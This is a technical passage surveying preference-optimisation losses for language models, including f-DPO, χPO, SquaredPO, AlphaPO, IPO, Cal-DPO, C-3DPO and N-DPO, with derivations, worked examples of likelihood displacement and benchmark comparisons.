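Let $t = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so that the log-ratio is $\log t$. An *f-divergence* measures how far a policy is from the reference model by

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(t), \qquad f(1) = 0.$$

Choosing $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the KL divergence in the RLHF objective. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) replaced this function with others in *Beyond Reverse KL* and derived the matching losses, which they call f-DPO.

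To see where the reward comes from, suppose a policy is already optimal and consider moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another. Each unit of probability on a response earns $r(x,y)$ and raises the penalty by $\beta f'(t)$, where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$. If $r - \beta f'(t)$ were larger for one response than for another, moving probability towards it would improve the objective. At the optimum this quantity must therefore be the same for every response. Calling it $\lambda(x)$ gives

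$$r(x,y) = \beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) + \lambda(x).$$

Since $\lambda(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts two rewards, just as $\beta \log Z(x)$ does in DPO. For the KL divergence, $f'(t) = \log t + 1$, and the constant 1 also cancels, leaving DPO's reward.

The argument fails if the optimal policy gives some response zero probability, because then no probability can be moved away from that response. This cannot happen if the derivative of $f(t)$ tends to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. Giving even a very bad response a small enough probability then reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the reward. The chi-squared divergence, with $f(t) = \frac{1}{2}(t-1)^2$, does not meet this condition because its derivative at zero is −1.

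Changing the penalty did not improve accuracy in the first experiments. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons with six penalties. The usual one, reverse KL, gave the highest alignment accuracy (67.2%) and the least varied text. Forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses, raised the share of distinct word pairs from 15% to 21%, but accuracy fell to 54.3%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two, came close to reverse KL in both accuracy and variety.

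### Curvature and policies A and B

Policy B is policy A with both responses 7 nats less probable. How this shift changes the margin depends on the shape of the reward as a function of the log-ratio. If the reward is linear, both rewards fall equally and the margin stays the same. A convex reward is steeper at high log-ratios, so the winning response loses more reward than the losing one and the margin shrinks. A concave reward is steeper at low log-ratios, so the margin grows. The table applies four penalties to the running example at $\beta = 0.1$.

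| Penalty | Reward divided by $\beta$ | Shape | Margin, A | Margin, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | $\log t$ | straight | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\log(2t/(1+t))$ | concave | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Forward KL | $-1/t$ | concave | 15 | 16,000 |
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | $t + \log t$ | convex | 1.44 | 0.70 |

Each response's incentive weight is the slope of the reward curve at that response, multiplied by a factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ that both responses share. When the winning response has the higher log-ratio, a convex reward therefore gives it more weight than the losing response, and a concave reward gives it less.

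### Chi-squared preference optimisation

The convex reward in the last row comes from Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation, the exploitation of errors in a learned reward. If rewards span a range $R$, the KL-penalised optimum can multiply a response's probability by as much as $e^{R/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 for $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Adding the chi-squared divergence to the penalty lowers this limit to roughly $1 + R/\beta$, or 11. The KL term remains only to keep every probability above zero, and the guarantee below holds even if its weight is very small. The resulting method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), replaces $\log t$ in DPO's loss with $t + \log t$ and clips extreme margins.

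The difference is largest for rare responses. Suppose the reference model gives a response a probability of 1%, and its estimated reward is 1 while all other responses have an estimated reward of 0. At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-penalised optimum raises its probability to 99.6%, while the mixed penalty raises it to 8.7%. The smaller increase is useful if the estimate rests on little data, but it loses reward if the response really is that good.

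Huang and colleagues turn the caution into a guarantee. They measure how well the reference model covers a policy by

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts. The reference model itself scores 1, and a policy that always gives one particular response scores one divided by that response's reference probability. With $n$ preference pairs and a suitable $\beta$, the amount by which χPO's average true reward falls short of any comparison policy $\pi^*$ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

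$$V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies considered and $V$ bounds the difference between any two implicit rewards. The only coverage that affects the bound is that of the comparison policy. The corresponding results for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy the model can express, so a single poorly covered policy can make them uninformative.

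The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. Judges must follow the Bradley-Terry model, the language model must be able to express the optimal policy (it can't in Gopalan and colleagues' example), and training must find the exact minimum of the loss. Both responses in each pair must also come from the reference model, which isn't true of datasets such as OLMo 3's, where other models wrote the answers. The best $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which is unknown in advance, and a $\beta$ chosen without it gives a bound proportional to $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root. The factor $e^{2R}$, which Huang and colleagues regard as unavoidable under Bradley-Terry, is about 400 for $R = 3$.

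They illustrate the benefit with one prompt and four responses. Two are common, and two are so rare that a small dataset may include neither. One of the rare responses has a reward of 1 and the other 0. The model encodes this, but without data it can't determine which is which, and it may assign the two rewards the wrong way round. Setting the rare responses' probabilities to 5% and $\beta$ to 0.1 gives the following policies when the assignment is wrong.

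| Response | True reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| Common, poor | 0 | 40% | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| Rare, good | 1 | 5% | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| Rare, wrongly taken for good | 0 | 5% | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| Average true reward | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

DPO lowers the probability of both responses in the data, including the preferred one. This is displacement by extrapolation, since the probability moves to a response that was never compared with another. χPO instead raises the probability of the preferred response. Huang and colleagues also show that adding a fine-tuning term over the reference model's responses doesn't fix DPO in this setting.

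Displacement can also come from overlapping gradients, and χPO partly protects against this. At the start both ratios are 1 and both slopes are 2, so the first step points in the same direction as DPO's. The weights then separate as the losing response becomes less probable. In the earlier example, the winning response needed 1.2 times the losing one's weight to stop falling. If the gradients stayed fixed, it would reach that point after losing about 0.05 nats. This protection disappears once a response has fallen a long way. Under policy B the winning response's ratio is $e^{-5}$, or 0.007, so the added $t$ is negligible and the loss behaves like DPO's.

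### Nonconvex penalties and SquaredPO

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, drop the usual requirement that $f$ be convex. They prove that, when $f'(t)$ has a limit at zero, an f-DPO loss can be derived from the penalised objective exactly when that limit is minus infinity.

Their second condition concerns displacement. The same f-DPO loss also follows from a different objective, which penalises departures from the reference model only on responses in the dataset. Suppose some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as the winning response's, which is likely when the dataset holds two responses per prompt. The policy can put probability on that outside response without penalty. An optimal policy therefore gives a response in the dataset no more probability than it has at the point where $f$ stops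 falling, because any more would increase the penalty without earning more reward than the outside response. If $f$ has its minimum at a ratio $c$ of at most 1, every response in the dataset ends with at most $c$ times its reference probability.

For the KL divergence, $c$ is $1/e$, so the log-probabilities of both winning and losing responses fall by at least 1 nat. For χPO's penalty, $c$ is 0.57. Pipano and colleagues call a function *displacement-resistant* if its minimum is at a ratio of 1 or more. They prove that this condition is necessary for avoiding displacement, but not that it is sufficient. If the minimum is at exactly 1, the probabilities no longer have to fall, but by the same argument the winning response still can't rise above its reference probability.

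How far the winning response's probability falls depends more on how steep $f$ is at low ratios than on where $f$ has its minimum. At the optimum of the restricted objective, $\beta f'(t)$ equals the response's reward minus the reward of the best outside response. If the winning response's reward is 1 lower than the best outside response's and $\beta$ is 0.1, its log-ratio is −11 under KL and −10 under χPO's penalty.

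The function they chose, $f(t) = \frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, meets both conditions and would give a log-ratio of only −1.7 in the same case. The loss is called SquaredPO, and its reward is

$$\beta\,\frac{\log t}{t}.$$

Pipano and colleagues describe this as DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each response, divided by the response's current ratio, so that the penalty grows as a response loses probability. The reward is concave over the range that matters here and gives policy B a margin of about 195,000, compared with 74 for policy A, even though SquaredPO is meant to resist displacement. Both margins are so large that training on the pair would have stopped long before the policy reached A or B.

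The next table shows how much the probability of one response must change, with the other's held fixed, to reach a margin of 3 (a predicted preference of 95%) at $\beta = 0.01$, the value used in the paper's experiments.

| Loss | Rise in the winning response alone | Fall in the losing response alone |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 300 nats | 300 nats |
| χPO | 5.7 nats | 299 nats |
| SquaredPO | impossible | 4.3 nats |

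A convex reward lets the model satisfy the loss with a small increase in the winning response's probability, while a concave reward lets it do so with a small decrease in the losing response's probability. SquaredPO, whose reward is concave, limits displacement because training has little time to lower the winning response's probability along with the losing one's. However, it barely rewards increases in the winning response's probability. The reward peaks when that response is $e$ times as probable as under the reference model, and beyond that point the loss pushes its probability back down.

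Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with those of the starting model.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Unlike DPO, SquaredPO doesn't deteriorate badly with longer training. But its score stays within about a point of the 50% that an unchanged model would get, so it may be robust partly because it changed the model little. All three losses used the same settings, which were standard for DPO. Pipano and colleagues note that these settings may have held SquaredPO back, but they also gave DPO an extremely weak penalty in a four-epoch run. After one epoch, the three models scored within half a point of one another on AlpacaEval 2.

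The evidence on displacement is stronger. Winning responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but by less, and the most extreme drops disappeared. Of the winning responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing it in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. For a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model trained on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% and 1.6%.

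### AlphaPO's power function

Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, changed the shape of SimPO's reward. They started from a family of f-DPO rewards of the form $\beta(1 - t^{-\alpha})/\alpha$. In place of the ratio $t$, they used the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, $p = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\frac{1 - p^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

When $\alpha$ is close to zero, $p^{-\alpha}$ is approximately $1 - \alpha \log p$, so the reward approaches SimPO's $\beta \log p$. At $\alpha = -1$ the reward is $\beta(p - 1)$, which is linear in $p$. The f-DPO derivation allows only $\alpha = 0$, which gives DPO, and values between 0 and 1. AlphaPO has no reference model and does not rely on that derivation, so $\alpha$ can be any number. The loss keeps SimPO's target margin.

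The reward is a concave function of $\log p$ when $\alpha$ is positive and a convex function when $\alpha$ is negative. These are the margins in the running example, leaving out $\beta$ and the target.

| $\alpha$ | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| 0 (SimPO) | 0.415 | 0.450 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 3.65 | 4.64 |

The two policies tie at an $\alpha$ of about −0.5 rather than zero because the lengths already give B an advantage under SimPO. Policy A comes out ahead only if the reward is convex enough to outweigh that advantage.

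Convexity reduces the weight on the winning response in pairs that the policy misranks. At $\alpha = -1$ the slope is $p$ itself, so the winner gets little weight because its tokens are improbable. Gupta and colleagues prove a matching result for one pair whose gradients overlap. The winning response gains probability when $\alpha$ is above a certain threshold if the policy misranks the pair by length-normalised log-probability, and when $\alpha$ is below that threshold if the policy ranks it correctly, so no single $\alpha$ ensures that winning responses gain probability in both kinds of pair.

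The reward function's shape also determines which pairs get most of the training. Gupta and colleagues give an example with one-token responses whose log-probabilities are −1 and −2.

| $\alpha$ | Gradient, correctly ranked pair | Gradient, misranked pair |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1.26 | 3.41 |
| 0.25 | 1.63 | 7.05 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 0.00000002 | 383 |

A large positive $\alpha$ almost stops training on correctly ranked pairs and concentrates it on misranked ones, while a large negative $\alpha$ weakens the gradient for both.

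These effects help to explain the likelihood curves. Gupta and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B models for one epoch with $\alpha$ between −2 and 2. Displacement was greatest when $\alpha$ was near zero. In the first tenth of the epoch, when many pairs were still misranked, winning responses became more probable for every $\alpha$ above −2.

Scores on AlpacaEval 2 peaked at a slightly positive $\alpha$ and dropped faster for negative values. A positive $\alpha$ favours policy B in the running example, but that pair is correctly ranked per token throughout. The example also leaves out the misranked pairs and the early end to training. Gupta and colleagues attribute the better scores to milder displacement than SimPO's. They also argue that a small fall in the winning response's probability can be useful.

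The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The models generated the responses themselves, and one of two reward models, PairRM or ArmoRM, picked the winners and losers.

| Starting model and labeller | DPO | SimPO | AlphaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | 39.2% | 42.1% | 45.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 47.2% | 51.7% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ArmoRM | 67.8% | 73.7% | 74.1% |

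With PairRM's labels, AlphaPO's relative gain over SimPO was 7% to 10% for Llama 3 and Mistral, and its gain over DPO was about 50% on Mistral. On Gemma 2, its advantage over SimPO was only 0.4 points, and it scored lower than DPO on Arena-Hard (57.7% against 60.7%). Gupta and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length and that its judge favours longer answers. They also tuned $\alpha$ for each model. Since SimPO is AlphaPO with $\alpha$ fixed at zero, tuning this extra setting would be expected to produce some gain by itself.

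## Fixing the level of the reward as well as the margin

SquaredPO and AlphaPO change how quickly the reward rises and falls, but their losses, like DPO's, keep shrinking as the margin grows. Other losses set a target value, either for the margin or for each response's reward. A preference label only records which response won, so the target has to come from an assumption or further data.

### IPO's finite target

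If one response wins every comparison, DPO's loss has no minimum. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 100% preference requires an infinite difference in reward, so the best policy would give the losing response zero probability. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is true for every value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty fails to keep the policy close to the reference model when labels are unanimous. Unanimous labels are common because many datasets record only one judgement per pair. Even with three randomly chosen judges, all would pick the same winner about half the time if 80% of people preferred it.

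RLHF is less prone to this problem. In practice, its explicit reward model never assigns infinite rewards, and this underfitting keeps the policy closer to the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability that a response beats another one drawn from the data. This probability can't exceed 1, so it can't overwhelm the KL penalty. Let $h$ be the winning response's log-ratio minus the losing one's, in nats. A recorded win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and IPO fits $h$ to the outcome divided by $\beta$. Each pair enters in both orders, which gives the errors $(h - 1/\beta)^2$ and $(-h - 0)^2$. Their average is, up to a constant,

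$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5 nats. If judges disagree about a pair, the two kinds of label push $h$ in opposite directions and its best value is smaller. The table compares the optimal log-ratio margins for a prompt with one pair and many judgements.

| Judges preferring the first response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 nats | 1 nat |
| 70% | 8.5 nats | 2 nats |
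| 90% | 22 nats | 4 nats |
| 99% | 46 nats | 4.9 nats |
| 100% | no limit | 5 nats |

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *C-3DPO* that the squared loss is not what makes the margin finite. IPO's target of $1/(2\beta)$ nats is a reward margin of 0.5, at which the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 62% preference, so IPO treats every label as if 62% of judges agreed with it. Conservative DPO gets a finite margin from DPO's own loss by assuming that a small share of labels are wrong. If that share is 10%, its target at $\beta = 0.1$ is 22 nats.

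IPO sets the same target margin for every pair, which is too large for a near-tie and may be too small for an obvious difference. It can also leave pairs misranked. In the running example, the reference model favours the losing response by 10 nats, and a 5-nat margin only halves that gap. Ranking the pair correctly would take a $\beta$ below 0.05. In *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho objects that DPO also allows misranking, and gives the reference model's gap its own coefficient, which developers can reduce to zero.

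IPO gives policies A and B the same loss, $(7-5)^2 = 4$, because both have a log-ratio margin of 7 nats. Both margins exceed the 5-nat target, so the next update would directly push the winning response's probability down and the losing one's up, even though policy B has already made the winning response much less probable.

### Taking the margin from votes or a reward model

A developer who knows how strongly people prefer a response can set a different target for each pair. *iREPO* (Le, Shu and colleagues, 2024) sets these targets from votes. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, a panel of human or AI judges compares them in pairs, and a ranking algorithm estimates each response's strength. The loss then fits the reward margin between the strongest and weakest responses to the log-odds that the strongest beats the weakest. For a single pair, this target is the same as DPO's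 optimum in the table above.

Small panels make this target noisy. If the log-odds were computed directly from nine votes on one pair, a 5–4 result would give a target of 2.2 nats, an 8–1 result 21 nats, and a 9–0 result an infinite target. Estimating strengths from all the comparisons at once helps, but a response that beats every rival unanimously still has no finite strength.

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, take the target from an explicit reward model. They also start from DPO's tendency towards infinite rewards when each pair has few annotations. If the reward model gives the responses scores $s_w$ and $s_l$, the distillation loss is

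$$\big(\beta h - (s_w - s_l)\big)^2.$$

The reward model has learned from the whole dataset, so it can assign a small reward difference to a pair whose only label was a close call. But distillation brings back the separate network that DPO removed, and the policy will copy that network's mistakes. If the reward model overrates long answers, for example, the target margins will favour them too. To guard against such errors, Fisch and colleagues distil from a family of reward models, hoping that at least one reasonably reflects people's preferences. They report that this makes the policy more robust when the preference data are skewed.

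Distillation still fixes only the margin. If the reward model's scores for the two responses differed by 0.7, policies A and B would both fit perfectly. However, a reward model can also score responses outside the pair, and comparison with a third response could separate the two policies.

### One equation for two probabilities

Asadi and colleagues call the pairwise problem *underspecified*. Suppose the target preference is $1-\varepsilon$ for the winning response and $\varepsilon$ for the losing one. A policy reaches zero error on the pair whenever

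$$\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = \eta\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x), \qquad \eta = \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

This is one equation with two unknown probabilities. In the paper's example, $\beta$ is 1, $\varepsilon$ is 1/11, and the reference model gives the winning response a probability of 0.02 and the losing one 0.01, which makes $\eta$ equal to 20. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy the equation, and so do 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper prints 0.0002 for the last number, which doesn't fit the ratio.) The two probabilities can't sum to more than 1, but both can fall towards zero in this ratio without increasing the loss.

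Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's loss has a unique minimum when the comparisons cover every response the reference model can produce. In that case, the only change that leaves the loss unchanged is adding the same constant to every response's raw score, which doesn't alter the policy. With a single pair per prompt, the minimum isn't unique, because adding a constant to the scores of only those two responses also leaves the loss unchanged but moves probability between the pair and all other responses.

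Underspecification explains why a pairwise loss allows displacement, but not why training so often lowers both probabilities when it could equally well raise them. Explaining that still requires the overlapping gradients described earlier.

### Cal-DPO's target for each response

The most direct repair is to say what each reward should be. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, add two squared errors to the preference loss. If $u$ is the winning response's log-ratio and $v$ the losing one's, the loss is

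$$-\log\sigma(u - v) + \left(u - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(v + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the targets are +5 and −5 nats. Policy A misses them by 3 and 0, so its squared errors sum to 9. Policy B misses them by 10 and 7, so its sum is 149. The untrained reference model's sum is 50, so policy B is worse than no training by this measure.

The squared terms dominate. The first term has no $\beta$ and is already below 0.001 for both policies. Indeed, Asadi and colleagues describe another method, SPPO, as Cal-DPO without the DPO loss. Rearranging the two squares shows what they do:

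$$\frac{1}{2}\left(u - v - \frac{1}{\beta}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{2}(u + v)^2.$$

The first part is an IPO loss with a target twice as large (10 nats in the example). The second part penalises any shift common to both log-ratios and accounts for the whole difference between policies A and B.

In the earlier example of overlapping gradients, where the winning response needed 1.2 times the losing one's weight, Cal-DPO would at first lower the winning response's probability because it starts with equal weights. The losing response would approach its target faster, so its weight would shrink. If the gradients stayed fixed, the winning response's log-probability would fall by only about 0.08 nats before it began to rise.

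When Xiao and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and on Reddit summaries, the winning responses' average reward fell below zero under DPO but stayed positive and kept rising under Cal-DPO, as intended. The table gives benchmark scores after training Zephyr-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned Mistral model, on UltraFeedback. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and ARC contains school science questions.

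| Loss | GSM8K | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 3.2 | 58.3 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 10.5 | 61.3 |
| IPO | 27.1 | 11.5 | 60.8 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 13.3 | 57.0 |
| Cal-DPO | 34.9 | 21.7 | 63.2 |

In mathematics, Cal-DPO is only slightly ahead of CPO, which also did well in the tests by Meng and colleagues. The scores in the table come from the paper that introduced Cal-DPO, and a later section covers the method's rank in controlled tests.

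The targets have a weak basis. Xiao and colleagues would prefer to use true rewards, but they usually have only labels, so they assign 1/2 to every winner and −1/2 to every loser. A poor answer that beat a worse one therefore gets the same target as an excellent answer. If a label is wrong, Cal-DPO makes the inferior response about 148 times as probable as before, but it stops there, while DPO would keep widening the margin.

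Cal-DPO's definition of calibration also leaves out a term. It sets the log-ratio equal to $r(x,y)/\beta$, whereas DPO's derivation gives $r(x,y)/\beta - \log Z(x)$. The two agree only if $Z(x) = 1$, which depends on the level of the rewards. Xiao and colleagues conclude from an upper bound on the RLHF objective that Cal-DPO and RLHF share an optimal policy, but if $Z(x)$ is not 1, no policy can meet all the targets in the squared loss, because its probabilities would not sum to one. A single long response can easily gain 5 nats over the reference model, which makes it about 148 times as probable. But responses that together hold more than 0.7% of the reference model's probability can't all gain that much, so a model can't extend the target for winning responses to every ordinary good answer.

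### Constraining the pair's combined probability

Asadi and colleagues leave the margin to the DPO loss and add the missing second equation. Their method, C-3DPO (also known as C2-DPO), takes an increasing or decreasing function $\varphi$ and requires

$$\varphi(\pi_\theta(y_w)) + \varphi(\pi_\theta(y_l)) = \varphi(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)) + \varphi(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)).$$

If this holds exactly and the policy reaches the target preference, the winning response must be more probable than under the reference model and the losing one less probable. The winning response must have the higher log-ratio, so if the losing response's probability had not fallen, the winning response's would have risen and the sum of the log-ratios would have changed. The same argument rules out a fall in both.

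Setting $\varphi(p) = \log p$ requires the two log-ratios to sum to zero, while $\varphi(p) = p$ requires the pair's total probability to stay the same. The choice matters a lot for long responses. Suppose training widens the log-ratio margin in the running example to 7 nats. Under the logarithmic constraint, the winning response gains 3.5 nats and the losing one loses 3.5. Under the total-probability constraint, the winning response gains 6.95 nats and the losing one loses only 0.05, because the losing response initially held nearly all of the pair's probability. If the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses were swapped, then under this second constraint the winning response would gain almost nothing and the losing one would lose about 7 nats.

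In practice C-3DPO uses a penalty, so the guarantee no longer applies. Its squared version adds $\lambda$ times these amounts to the DPO loss:

| Penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic constraint | 0 | 9 | 289 |
| Total probability | 0 | 25 | 143 |

Asadi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0002. With the logarithmic constraint and $\beta = 0.1$, the winning response's incentive weight would be 1.07 times the losing one's under policy A and 1.5 times under policy B. The correction is almost absent at first and strengthens as both probabilities fall. In the example that needs a ratio of 1.2, the correction would be strong enough at policy A's margin only once the log-ratios summed to about −7.5 nats.

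Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-SFT with the logarithmic version and with the version that preserves total probability, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each model's responses to 200 prompts with DPO's. The logarithmic version did better of the two. It also scored higher than DPO, Cal-DPO and SPPO on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. Training a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model this way also gave better results than DPO. For GPT-J's summaries of Reddit posts, the advantage appeared mainly at higher sampling temperatures, where generation is more random.

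The constraint keeps the pair's combined level where the reference model put it, but that level will often be wrong. If both responses are bad, probability should move to answers outside the pair, and if both are good, both should gain. The constraint also requires the log-ratios to average zero. When both responses come from the reference model, the average is minus the KL divergence between the reference model and the policy, as an earlier section showed, so it can be zero only if the policy hasn't changed. Asadi and colleagues themselves found that raising the winning response's probability doesn't always give the best model, and that the best results usually came from raising the probability of some unseen answers.

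### Normalised rewards

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) derive a similar penalty from the partition function. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels in the DPO loss, so they argue that nothing in training keeps the rewards properly normalised. A language model's probabilities always sum to 1, so the partition function should stay at 1.

They illustrate this with a reference model that gives 0.4 to a losing response, 0.3 to a winning one and 0.3 to a third that never appears in the data. DPO can lower the first two scores and leave the third unchanged. With made-up values of 0.1 for the losing response and 0.15 for the winning one, the three scores would sum to 0.55. After rescaling to sum to one, the winning response would have a probability of 27%, down from 30%, and the unseen response would have 55%. If the pair kept its total of 0.7 with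 the same ratio, the losing response would have 0.28, the winning one 0.42, and the unseen one would stay at 0.3.

The unscaled scores in this example are a teaching device, because a real model's softmax normalises its output at every step. What training can change is the pair's share of the total. The first penalty that Im and colleagues write down is in fact the same as C-3DPO's squared penalty on total probability. Since whole-response probabilities are tiny and sensitive to length, they replace them with $\bar\pi$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

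$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2.$$

Adding this term to a length-normalised DPO loss gives N-DPO, and adding it to SimPO gives N-SimPO. The quantities inside the logarithm are no longer probabilities from a single distribution, so preserving their sum doesn't strictly preserve the probability of unseen responses.

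In the running example, the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is 0.0008 for policy A and 0.033 for policy B, so it favours A, the right policy, but only weakly. The preference loss favours B because the log-ratios are divided by length, which also favoured B in SimPO. At $\beta = 3$, the value chosen for Llama, that loss is 0.476 for A and 0.437 for B. The penalty would reverse this order only if $\lambda$ were above about 1.2, and Im and colleagues tried no value above 0.1. If the two responses were the same length, the preference loss would be the same for both policies, and even a small $\lambda$ would favour A.

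Their measurements of individual tokens are more distinctive. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the largest fall within a response was typically around 10 nats. A fall of that size in one token is greater than the winning response's entire fall under policy B. In Mistral, the 5% of tokens that fell most account for about two thirds of the net fall in log-probability, and in OLMo fewer than 2% of tokens account for a similar share. Many of these tokens are fragments of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Most of the wording is barely affected, which may explain why a model can write better answers while its winning responses become less probable.

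The gradient pushes harder on improbable tokens, but by less than Im and colleagues' argument suggests. They argue that these tokens dominate the gradient because its formula divides by each token's probability, which suggests that a token at 0.1% gets 900 times the push of one at 90%. The push on a token's raw score is proportional to one minus its probability, so the ratio is only about ten. When the pair's total has fallen, the penalty therefore mostly raises the probability of improbable tokens.

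On Llama, the penalty worked as intended. Winning responses kept roughly their original likelihood under N-DPO, and the extreme drops in the likelihood of single tokens became smaller. Results for answer quality and general ability were mixed across models. In the table, the first four columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last four give the average change, in points, on seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

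| Model | DPO | N-DPO | SimPO | N-SimPO | DPO, change | N-DPO, change | SimPO, change | N-SimPO, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.7% | 25.5% | 26.3% | 26.1% | −2.8 | −1.0 | −3.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 25.5% | −3.3 | +3.0 | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| OLMo 7B | 9.0% | 9.9% | 5.2% | 8.7% | −1.6 | +0.7 | −0.7 | −4.8 |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models. (The abstract claims a relative gain of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama, but the gain calculated from these scores is 15%.) N-SimPO beat SimPO on only one measure each for Llama and OLMo, and on neither for Mistral.

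N-DPO also divides by length, so only part of its gain comes from the penalty. In a separate comparison that used length normalisation throughout, adding the penalty raised length-controlled win rates by 0.7 to 1.9 points. N-DPO also beat both DPOP (explained in a later section), which penalises the policy only when the winning response's probability falls, and a DPO loss with an added fine-tuning term.

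The token measurements for the other two models support the proposed mechanism less well. For Mistral, the average token's log-ratio was −0.30 under DPO and −0.48 under N-DPO. For OLMo, it was −0.16 under DPO and −0.38 under N-DPO, so the average fall was larger with the penalty for both models. N-DPO's learning rate was about three times DPO's in both cases, which could explain the larger fall. Even so, N-DPO's better answers on these models can't be credited to less displacement.

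## Scoring winning and losing responses separately

C-3DPO and N-DPO control a pair's combined level with a penalty, but the main part of each loss still compares the two responses. Other methods instead give each response its own loss. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, divide preference losses into these two kinds. A *pairwise loss*, such as that of DPO, IPO, SimPO or ORPO, depends on the difference between two rewards. A *pointwise loss* raises the winning response's reward and lowers the losing one's, whatever the gap between them. In a test covered in a later section, they found that the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses affects answer quality more than the choice of reward does.

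The simplest pointwise loss keeps DPO's implicit reward and treats each response as a separate yes-or-no classification:

$$-\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l).$$

In the running example, the rewards for the winning and losing responses are 0.2 and −0.5 under policy A, and −0.5 and −1.2 under policy B. The loss is 1.07 for A and 1.24 for B, so it favours A, whereas DPO's loss is the same for both. However, B's loss is still lower than the untrained reference model's, which is 1.39. A model can therefore lower this loss through displacement if the losing response's reward falls far enough.

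The protection depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the same log-ratios give a loss of 0.13 for A and 5.01 for B, so B is much worse than no training. When $\beta$ is small, the rewards stay near zero, where the curve $-\log\sigma$ is almost straight. The loss then falls with the winning reward at about the same rate as it rises with the losing reward. It therefore depends almost entirely on the difference between the two, much like a pairwise loss.

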